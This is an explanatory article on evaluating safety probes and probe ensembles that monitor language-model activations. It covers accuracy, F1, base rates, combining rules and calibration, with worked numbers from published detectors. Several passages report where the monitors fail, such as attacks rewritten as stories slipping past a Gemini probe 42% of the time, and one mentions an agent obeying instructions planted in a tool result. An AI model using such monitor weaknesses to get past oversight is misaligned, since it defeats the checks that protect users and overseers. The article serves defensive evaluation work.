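# Calibration and reliability in ensembles of safety probes: how to read mean accuracy and F1

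## Safety probes, ensembles and reported scores

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model and gives each input a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be harmful, deceptive or high-stakes. Developers use probes as monitors, where a high score can block a reply or send the conversation to a slower and more accurate check. They can also combine the outputs of several probes, called an ensemble, into one score or decision. Evaluations usually measure how often these detectors' decisions are right, which can be done without testing whether their scores can serve as probabilities.

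### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand numbers long, called activations. Simple classifiers can often use these activations to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or whether a request is harmful.

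Write h for the activations of one token at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A probe's logit is the weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and a sigmoid converts it to a score between 0 and 1. In a toy case with two activations h = (1.5, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

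To train the probe, the developer collects texts labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless and runs them through the language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the probe's total loss small, where a harmful text contributes −log(score) and a harmless one −log(1 − score). With the score of 0.82 above, the loss is 0.20 if the text is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a confident correct prediction. This procedure is ordinary logistic regression. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes some variation of it, on one layer's activations, as the baseline approach in the field.

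The formula scores one token, but labels usually apply to a whole text. To score the whole text, developers either average the logits over all tokens or take the highest average over any short stretch. The second method prevents the rest of a long document from diluting the score of a brief harmful passage.

The developer turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the monitor flags every input that scores above it. The toy input counts as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 and as harmless at 0.9. Training does not set the threshold, and one that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this failure for probes that detect harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

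### What the usual measures count

Once a threshold is in place, every labelled input falls into one of four groups. Suppose a probe reads 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful (a base rate of 10%):

| | Probe flags it | Probe lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless input | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

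- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 940/1,000 = 0.94.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/120 = 0.67.
- Recall, the share of harmful inputs that the probe catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/220 = 0.73.
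- False positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 40/900 = 0.044.

All five change when the threshold moves. They also don't reflect how far a score lies from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce a flag and count the same in the table.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It measures only how well the scores rank inputs, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

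A good ranking does not guarantee a usable alarm either. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen in advance to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao treats the result as tentative because the study had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand, but being two cases short is unlikely to explain why the probe missed all 38.

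A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often inputs belong to the positive class. According to *Probability calibration*, in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, about 80% of the inputs that such a classifier scores near 0.8 belong to that class. For a safety probe, the positive class is harmful inputs. If only 50% of the inputs scored near 0.8 are harmful, the probe is overconfident in that range, even though a threshold of 0.5 may still separate most harmful inputs from most harmless ones.

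### Two kinds of ensemble, and several ways to combine them

In one kind of ensemble, every probe estimates whether the same thing is true of the input, though the probes may differ in the layer they read, their random seed or their design. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, includes an ensemble of this kind called "LinearEnsemble". It has six linear probes at different depths of one model, from 30% to 90% of the way through its layers. Each probe has its own weights, and all six are trained on the same transcripts.

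In the other kind of ensemble, each probe has its own target. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses 55 linear probes, one for each subcategory of harm. These probes should disagree, because a request about fraud should score high on the fraud probe and low on the others.

The difference matters when someone averages the scores. If six members have the same target, each estimates the same probability, and so does their mean. But suppose one of 55 category probes scores an input at 0.99 and the other 54 score it at 0.01. The mean is 0.028, which is far too low as an estimate of the chance that the input is harmful in some way, even though every probe may be right about its own category.

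Developers combine ensemble members using a few common rules. In the example used here, five members with the same target give an input the scores 0.95, 0.55, 0.52, 0.20 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.5 throughout.

The average, or linear pool, is 0.46, so the ensemble lets the input pass. A majority vote flags it because three of the five scores exceed 0.5, giving a vote share of 0.6. The maximum is 0.95, which also flags it. A rule that flags the input if any member flags it makes the same decision as the maximum when all members share one threshold, but can differ when each has its own. The same five scores can therefore be reported as 0.46, 0.6 or 0.95, and a reader cannot interpret the number without knowing which rule produced it.

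The any-member rule catches more harmful inputs than any single member does, but it also raises more false alarms. If ten members each flag 5% of harmless inputs, and their false alarms are independent, the ensemble flags 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of them. Gao calculates this figure for a monitor with ten chances to raise an alarm during one task, and the same arithmetic applies to ten members that read one input. If the false alarms aren't independent, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how often the members wrongly flag the same inputs (their error correlation).

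The last option is to fit a second model, often another logistic regression, that takes the members' scores as inputs and learns how much weight to give each one. It works with either kind of ensemble. It needs labelled examples that the members did not train on, because members perform better on their own training data than on new data.

### Two detectors from January 2026

AI companies already run detectors like these on real traffic. Two papers from January 2026 describe systems at Anthropic and Google.

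*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's activations during every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, a separate language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, is run on the text. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This is an ensemble with one target, though only one of its two members is a probe.

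Averaging logits gives different numbers from averaging scores. If the probe gave 0.99 and the classifier 0.50, averaging their logits would give a combined score of 0.93, while averaging their scores with the same weights would give 0.77. A sensible threshold can be set on either number, but at most one of them can be the probability that the exchange is harmful.

The evidence for combining the probe with a small external classifier comes from about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to attack its safeguards. Together, the two let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for each pair on the test set, which favours the combinations somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair. The probe's scores also correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and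 the researchers attribute the gain to these complementary signals.

In a month-long trial of the finished system on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. The researchers use the word "calibrated" only for choosing a threshold, which they set so that their classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They report no calibration error and include no plot of scores against observed frequencies.

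Google's probes check the prompts that users send to Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design from 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. They then combined their chosen probe with a language model, although they could have used the 100 probes as an ensemble. This cascade has two thresholds. The probe classifies prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper threshold as harmful, and the language model classifies the rest. A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

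Kramár and colleagues report error rates separately for four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The paper ranks its detectors by a single weighted average of such rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This probe's average is 2.64%, and readers could not infer the 42% miss rate from it.

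The paper contains no measure of calibration. The cascade treats a middling score as a sign of uncertainty, but it doesn't need calibrated probabilities to do so, because the researchers pick the two thresholds by their effect on labelled data. A threshold of 0.7 works equally well whether 70% or 30% of the inputs at that score are harmful. Anthropic's system doesn't need calibrated probabilities either. Both teams wanted good decisions at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and they measured that. The lack of a calibration measure becomes a problem only when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to tell a human reviewer how likely an alert is to be genuine.

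Later work also uses "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 probe from the company Reflection AI that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations "when calibrated to flag at most 5%" of benign validation conversations. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of the benign conversations in the main test set and 0.56% of a separate collection of benign coding sessions, so the false positive rate depended on the traffic as well as the probe.

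Reports on larger groups of probes often reduce all this to two averages. A typical summary might read "ten probes, mean accuracy 0.94, mean F1 0.93". Both figures come from evaluating each probe alone, at its own threshold, and averaging the ten results. The summary omits whether the probes share a target, what data they were trained on and which rule combines their outputs. If the ensemble gives a new input a score of 0.9, what can a reader conclude about the probability that the input is harmful?

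## What accuracy and F1 measure, and what averaging them hides

A mean accuracy of 0.94 and a mean F1 of 0.93 don't show how likely an input with a score of 0.9 is to be positive, because both measures depend only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Averaging over ten probes removes more information, including how their mistakes overlap, which largely determines how well the ensemble performs.

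### Changing the scores without changing accuracy or F1

The toy input has a logit of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Multiplying the probe's weights and bias by ten raises the logit to 15 and the score to above 0.999999. Dividing them by ten instead lowers the logit to 0.15 and the score to 0.54. Every logit keeps its sign under both changes, so at a threshold of 0.5 all three versions of the probe flag the same inputs and have identical accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on any test set. But if the scores are read as probabilities, the three versions give the toy input probabilities ranging from 54% to over 99.9999%.

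More generally, let t be the threshold and let g be any function that replaces each score s with a new score g(s). If g(s) is above t exactly when s is above t, every input keeps its predicted label, so accuracy, F1 and every other ratio of true and false positives and negatives stay the same. The function g doesn't have to keep the scores in order. With t = 0.5, for example, it could turn every score above 0.5 into 0.51 and every other score into 0.49. That would usually change AUROC, which depends on the ranking. AUROC would not change if the weights grew tenfold, so detecting that growth takes a measure of calibration.

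Of these metrics, precision is the closest to a probability. If an ensemble's combined output has a precision of 0.67 on representative data, a flagged input has a 67% chance of being harmful. But that figure is an average over all flagged inputs, regardless of their scores. Averaging the members' precisions doesn't give the ensemble's precision, because the combined output can flag different inputs than the individual members do.

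Conversely, accuracy and F1 can change a great deal while the trained weights stay the same. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier with five categories of harm, compares two settings of one trained model. The developers first chose the thresholds and a rescaling of the scores to maximise F1 on a set of adversarial prompts. With those settings, the model flagged every safe input as crime. They then refitted both on a balanced set, which cut false alarms on safe text to 5.5% and gave a mean F1 of 0.952 across the categories. The high adversarial F1 did not reveal the problem because the adversarial set did not measure false alarms on safe text.

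### F1 and the base rate

F1 also depends on how common harmful inputs are in the test set. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. As shares of all inputs, the true positives are πr, the false negatives π(1 − r) and the false positives (1 − π)f. Substituting these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives:

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

For a probe with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the measures come out as follows:

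| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.950 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

In every row, the probe catches the same share of harmful inputs and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, while the proportion of harmful inputs changes. Among 10,000 inputs at a base rate of 1%, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags are false alarms. Accuracy barely changes between rows, and at a 1% base rate the probe is less accurate than a detector that never flags anything.

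Researchers often avoid accuracy when positives are rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.7% of the prompt-response pairs are harmful, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 96.3% accurate. The paper instead uses F1 for the harmful class and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Both are better suited to rare harm, but scores on either metric can't be compared with those from a balanced test set.

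High base rates inflate F1. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.02 at a base rate of 1%. An F1 of 0.70 can therefore be almost worthless on a balanced test set and very good at a base rate of 1%.

Public safety datasets span much of this range. In *BeaverTails* (2023), 55% to 57% of the question-answer pairs are unsafe, depending on the version. In ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users, fewer than 7% of the prompts are labeled unsafe, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). *AprielGuard* (2025) reports F1 on both datasets for 14 detectors, and 13 of them score lower on ToxicChat. One falls from 0.86 to 0.63. The datasets also differ in their texts and labels, so the base rate may not be the whole cause, but it could easily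 produce a fall that large. A detector with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.20 would have an F1 of 0.85 at a base rate of 57% and 0.38 at 7%.

Suppose a developer averages F1 over four test sets, and the probe from the table has the same recall and false positive rate on all of them. The mean F1 is 0.76 if three sets are balanced and one has a base rate of 1%, but 0.43 if one is balanced and three have a base rate of 1%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of test sets. The same problem can arise on a single test set when the ensemble's members have different targets, because targets such as fraud and self-harm will rarely be equally common in it.

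A developer can restate the results at a common base rate before comparing them. To move from a base rate of π to π′, the developer weights each harmful test input by π′/π and each harmless one by (1 − π′)/(1 − π), leaving the scores unchanged. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reweights two test sets, from 38% and 43% unsafe to 25%, 10% and 5%, to check whether its conclusions about score quality still hold. The method assumes that the harmful test inputs resemble the harmful inputs in the new setting, and that the harmless ones resemble its harmless inputs. This assumption can fail, as it did for the Reflection AI probe, whose false positive rate was ten times higher on the main test set than on coding sessions.

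### Three benchmark results from September 2026

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, September 2026) shows how much F1 scores can hide. It reports three F1 scores for probes trained on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The probes are small nonlinear neural networks with six layers and 12.6 million parameters. The last column of the table restates each F1 at a base rate of 1%, using the formula above and each dataset's approximate base rate.

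| Dataset | What the label describes | Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Machine-written prompt | 50% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 99.1% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | Answer to a question | about 55% | 0.841 | 0.814 | 82.7% | about 8% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | Prompt from a conversation with a chatbot | about 53% | 0.858 | 0.814 | 83.5% | about 10% |

Khatri and colleagues report the three results separately. The mean of the three is 88.4%, which is 11 points below the WildJailbreak result and about 5 above the other two, so it doesn't describe performance on any of the datasets. The gap between WildJailbreak and the other two matters more when the base rate is low. The implied false positive rate is 0.3% on WildJailbreak but roughly 15% on AEGIS 2.0 and 19% on BeaverTails, so at a base rate of 1%, nearly all the flags on the latter two would be wrong.

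The base rates are too similar to explain why the original F1 figures differ, so the difference must come from the data or the task. WildJailbreak is probably the easiest dataset. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced it, GPT-4 wrote both the 50,050 direct harmful prompts and the 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets, so probes can score almost perfectly with very few training examples. They do not link this to WildJailbreak in particular, but an F1 of 99% would be consistent with that finding.

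The AEGIS 2.0 figure has a different weakness, which is that the test set overlaps with the training data. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues audited the released files in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) and found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows share a prompt with the training data, where 34 of those have a different label. They removed the duplicates from the test set before scoring their own classifiers. Khatri and colleagues used the released splits and describe no such step, so they may have trained their probe on about a tenth of the test prompts.

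An average can also hide that one classifier is better on one dataset and worse on another. The guard model WildGuard, a separate language model that classifies text, has a published F1 of 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues' probe scores lower than WildGuard on BeaverTails and higher on AEGIS 2.0, but each averages about 83.1% over the two datasets. Despite the similar averages, a developer who needs to check answers would prefer WildGuard on this evidence, and one who needs to check prompts would prefer the probe.

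The BeaverTails test set has 1,733 unsafe pairs and 1,288 safe ones, according to *SAFETY-J* (2024), so a detector that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 72.9%. The probe's 82.7% is a modest gain over that baseline, and the 71.8% that Khatri and colleagues quote for another guard model, Llama Guard 2, is slightly below it.

### What disappears when the members are averaged

When all members are evaluated on the same test set, their mean accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen member classifies a randomly chosen test input correctly. This is a valid measure, but deployed ensembles don't pick one member at random for each input.

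Nine probes with an accuracy of 0.97 and one with 0.63 have a mean accuracy of 0.936, the same as ten probes that all score 0.936. The weak probe's effect on the ensemble depends on the combining rule and on the kind of mistake the probe makes. If the test set is balanced and the weak probe catches every harmful input, an accuracy of 0.63 means that it flags 74% of the harmless ones. Under the any-member rule, which flags an input if any probe does, the ensemble then flags at least 74% of harmless inputs. If the weak probe instead raises no false alarms and misses 74% of the harmful inputs, it doesn't make the ensemble worse under that rule. A majority vote would correct most of the weak probe's mistakes in either case, as long as the other nine rarely make the same ones.

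Outliers of this size do occur. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes to the base versions of four small language models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 0.60, 0.82 and 0.75 for three of the models and 0.18 for the fourth, Gemma-3. The mean of 0.59 does not reveal the failure on Gemma-3. A probe fitted directly to the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 had a recall of 0.75, so the information was still present, but the old probe used the wrong direction.

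Reporting the minimum next to the mean requires only one more number. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both for a small guard model whose F1 averages 90.9 over seven benchmarks, with a minimum of 83.5. The paper treats the lowest result as no less important than the highest.

The average also hides the size of each test set. A probe that is right on 47 of 50 inputs and one that is right on 4,700 of 5,000 both have an accuracy of 0.94, but one more mistake would lower the first by 2 points and the second by 0.02. The sample size for recall is the number of harmful inputs, which may be only 100 in a test set of 10,000. If members have test sets of different sizes, an unweighted mean gives the small ones too much influence. A probe with 98% accuracy on 5,000 inputs and another with 80% on 50 have a mean accuracy of 89%, although 97.8% of their combined decisions were right.

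### More than one mean F1

If the test sets are equally large, averaging their accuracies gives the same result as computing accuracy once over all the decisions. This isn't generally true of F1, so "mean F1" can refer to calculations that give different results.

Suppose one probe has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.67, so their mean F1 is also 0.67. But if a developer averages precision and recall across the probes first, both means are 0.75, and the F1 calculated from them is 0.75, which is higher than the F1 of either probe.

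Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compared these two formulas, which both appear in published work under the same name. They studied averages over the classes of one classifier, but their algebra applies equally to averages over probes. For n probes with precisions Pᵢ and recalls Rᵢ, the second result exceeds the first by:

gap = 2 / (n × Σ(Pᵢ + Rᵢ)) × Σ (PᵢRⱼ − PⱼRᵢ)² / ((Pᵢ + Rᵢ)(Pⱼ + Rⱼ))

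The last sum runs over all pairs of different probes. Because its terms are squares, the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1s. The two are equal only if every probe has the same ratio of precision to recall. For the pair above, the formula gives 2/(2 × 3) × 0.5625/2.25 = 0.083, which is the difference between 0.75 and 0.67.

The gap between the two formulas can approach 0.5. This would happen if half the probes had a precision near 1 and a recall near 0, and the other half had the reverse. Every probe would be nearly useless, with an F1 close to 0, but the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall would be near 0.5. Opitz and Burst also found cases in which the two formulas rank two classifiers in opposite orders. They recommend the mean of the individual F1 scores and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used.

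A third option is to add up the counts before calculating F1. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compared all three options in cross-validation, where a developer splits the data into parts called folds and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. In one text-classification task with 1% positives, precision in four folds was 100%, 80%, 24% and 38%, and recall was 100% in three folds and 75% in the last. For the same decisions, F1 was 69% when averaged across the folds, 73% when calculated from mean precision and mean recall, and 58% when calculated from the summed counts.

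Forman and Scholz tested different ways of computing F1 by simulating cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set to 80%. Only F1 computed from counts pooled across folds was nearly unbiased. The other methods were biased mainly when positives were rare, partly because precision is undefined when a classifier flags nothing in a fold. In another of their examples, the mean F1 was 67% when they counted such a fold as zero and 89% when they left it out.

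The recommendation to pool counts concerns one training method tested on separate parts of a dataset, and pooling doesn't give the F1 of an ensemble. If ten members read the same test inputs, pooling their counts includes every input ten times. The pooled F1 summarises the members' separate decisions more cleanly than the mean of their F1 scores, but the ensemble's F1 must be calculated from the decisions it makes after combining the members' outputs.

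### Three probes and ten inputs

The ensemble's performance depends partly on which inputs each member gets wrong, so even a complete list of the members' accuracies and F1 scores would not determine it.

Suppose three probes classify the same ten inputs, of which 1 to 6 are harmful and 7 to 10 are harmless. Each probe misses two harmful inputs and raises no false alarms, so each has an accuracy of 8/10 = 0.80 and an F1 of 8/(8 + 0 + 2) = 0.80. Mean accuracy and mean F1 are therefore both 0.80. The ensemble takes a majority vote, so it misclassifies an input when at least two of the three probes do.

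| Probe A misses | Probe B misses | Probe C misses | Inputs the vote gets wrong | Accuracy of the vote | F1 of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 0.67 |

When no two probes miss the same input, the two correct probes outvote the one that is wrong. The ensemble does no better than a single probe if all three miss the same inputs. In the last row, a different pair of probes misses each of inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the six individual misses produce three wrong majority votes, and the ensemble does worse than any of its members. The any-member rule would catch all six harmful inputs in that row, because one probe always flags the input that the other two miss.

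If the probes' mistakes were independent, the vote's accuracy would fall between the first two rows. With each probe wrong on a random 20% of inputs, at least two would be wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, and the vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Probes that never miss the same input do better than independent ones because whenever one is wrong, the others are right. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) found in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* that the largest gain over the individual classifiers' accuracy requires this kind of negative dependence, equally strong for every pair.

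Counting misses also limits how bad a vote can be. Three probes vote wrongly only when at least two of them miss, so the vote's error rate can be at most 1.5 times their mean error rate, which is the 30% in the last row. For large ensembles the factor approaches 2. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, cite this general limit and note that contrived cases reach it, so the mean error alone can't guarantee a lower one.

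A typical summary reports ten probes with a mean accuracy of 0.94, which is a mean error rate of 6%. The accuracy of their majority vote could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.00. The lower end requires exactly half the probes to miss the same 12% of inputs, all of them harmful, and the ensemble to let ties pass, so most real ensembles probably do better. Kim and colleagues describe a condition under which a vote is never worse than the average member, roughly that cases where most members are right outweigh cases where most are wrong. But a developer needs the members' individual decisions to check this, and a table of averages doesn't contain them.

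Knowing the disagreement rate as well as the mean accuracy narrows the range. For decisions between two classes, the vote's error rate is at most four times the mean error rate, minus twice the mean disagreement rate. The mean disagreement rate is taken over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. At a given mean accuracy, more disagreement lowers this limit. The limit is still loose. In the last row of the table, it is 53%, while the actual error rate is 30%.

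Different probes in an ensemble can catch different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 linear probes across varied configurations. Using the best single probe throughout raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is real when the type is known in advance. Two such probes could have the same average score and still fail on different kinds of deception.

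### Where the averages are useful

Means work well for comparing probe designs on one fixed test set, because the inputs, labels and base rate are the same for every design. The mean over several random seeds estimates how well a new probe of the same design would do. Wu and Wei compare two designs this way, with three seeds for each setting and 36,000 test examples per dataset. One is a linear probe that reads the last token at a single layer, and the other scores every token using all layers. The simpler probe gets close to its best performance with fewer labels, but on the Qwen2.5 models the larger one overtakes it when labels are plentiful. They use AUROC, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy and F1 if the same procedure sets every design's threshold.

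The measure still has to match the intended use. Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a harm probe across 12 models. The three methods had similar mean AUROCs (0.982, 0.975 and 0.962), but at a false positive rate of 1% their mean recalls were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.61. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms therefore has a clear reason to prefer the first method.

The best classifier on one test set may not be the best on another. Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned small language models as safety classifiers, with up to 15 seeds per design, and all of them beat a larger general-purpose model on the AEGIS 2.0 test set. But on harmless prompts that look harmful, the fine-tuned classifiers wrongly flagged 27% to 66%, while the larger model wrongly flagged 2% to 3%.

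Averages also help detect gross failures. If ten probes have a mean accuracy near 0.5 on a balanced test set, something basic has gone wrong, such as shuffled labels, activations from the wrong layer or a badly placed threshold. A high mean also limits how badly any single probe can perform. If ten probes average 0.94, each must have an accuracy of at least 0.40, because none of the other nine can exceed 1.

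## Calibration of a single probe

Suppose three probes classify the same 1,000 inputs, of which 500 are harmful. All three flag the same 500 inputs, 450 of which are harmful, and miss the other 50 harmful inputs. Each probe therefore has an accuracy and an F1 of 0.90. Each probe also gives only two scores, a high one for the inputs it flags and a low one for the rest.

| Score if flagged | Share harmful | Score if passed | Share harmful | Expected calibration error |
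|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.30 |

The last column is the average gap between a probe's scores and the observed shares of harmful inputs. Only the second probe's scores can serve as probabilities. The first probe's scores are too extreme and the third's are too cautious.

### What calibration requires

Write S for a probe's score and Y for the true label, with Y = 1 for harmful inputs. The probe is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives:

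P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p

The signed error at score p is p − P(Y = 1 | S = p). Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, call a classifier overconfident at a score above 0.5 if this error is positive, and underconfident if it is negative. Below 0.5 the signs swap, because a score of 0.01 means 99% confidence that the input is harmless. So the 0.99 probe is overconfident at both its scores.

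Neither accuracy nor ranking reveals this error. The three probes make identical decisions, and all have an AUROC of 0.90.

A calibrated probe can also be useless. Half the inputs in this test set are harmful, so a probe that scores every input 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. It lacks sharpness, which is how far scores spread from the base rate towards 0 and 1. Sharpness depends only on the scores, so it has no value without calibration. The 0.99 probe is sharper than the 0.90 probe, but the data don't support its extra confidence.

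### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most probes rarely give exactly the same score twice, so developers group similar scores into bins. The example below uses 1,000 inputs and five bins of equal width.

| Scores | Inputs | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
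| 0.6 to 0.8 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots these bins, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful inputs on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal. In this example, the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. If every point lay above the diagonal, the scores would be too low throughout.

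The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between the mean score and the share of harmful inputs, multiply it by the bin's share of all inputs, and add up the results:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.072

The weighting can make a serious error look small. Suppose a probe on real traffic scores 1% of inputs near 0.95, and only half of those are harmful. A reviewer who trusted the scores would expect almost twice as many harmful inputs in this bin as there are, but the bin adds only 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 to the ECE.

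A second version of ECE compares accuracy with the classifier's confidence in its own decision, which is the larger of p and 1 − p, instead of using the score. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) gives this definition, which is common for classifiers with many classes. For a probe, it can miss a calibration error completely. Suppose half the inputs score 0.2 and 30% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.8 and 90% of them are harmful. Every score is 0.10 too low, so the score-based ECE is 0.10. But the confidence is 0.8 for all inputs, and the decisions are right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, or 80% overall, so the confidence-based ECE is zero.

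### The effect of small test sets

ECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated probe. Suppose such a probe has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer tests it on 200 inputs, grouped by score into ten bins of about 20. In the bin around 0.75, the share of harmful inputs varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.097, and its average distance from 0.75 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.077. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel, and the expected ECE across all ten bins is about 0.07.

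If scores are evenly spread, the expected ECE of a calibrated probe is roughly 0.31 × √(number of bins / number of inputs). With ten bins, that is 0.10 for 100 inputs, 0.07 for 200 and 0.02 for 2,000. An ECE of 0.07 is no evidence of miscalibration on 200 inputs, but would be strong evidence on 20,000. The expected ECE is smaller if most scores lie near 0 or 1, where labels vary less. A developer can estimate it for a particular probe by repeatedly drawing artificial labels, each harmful with a probability equal to the input's score, and averaging the resulting ECEs.

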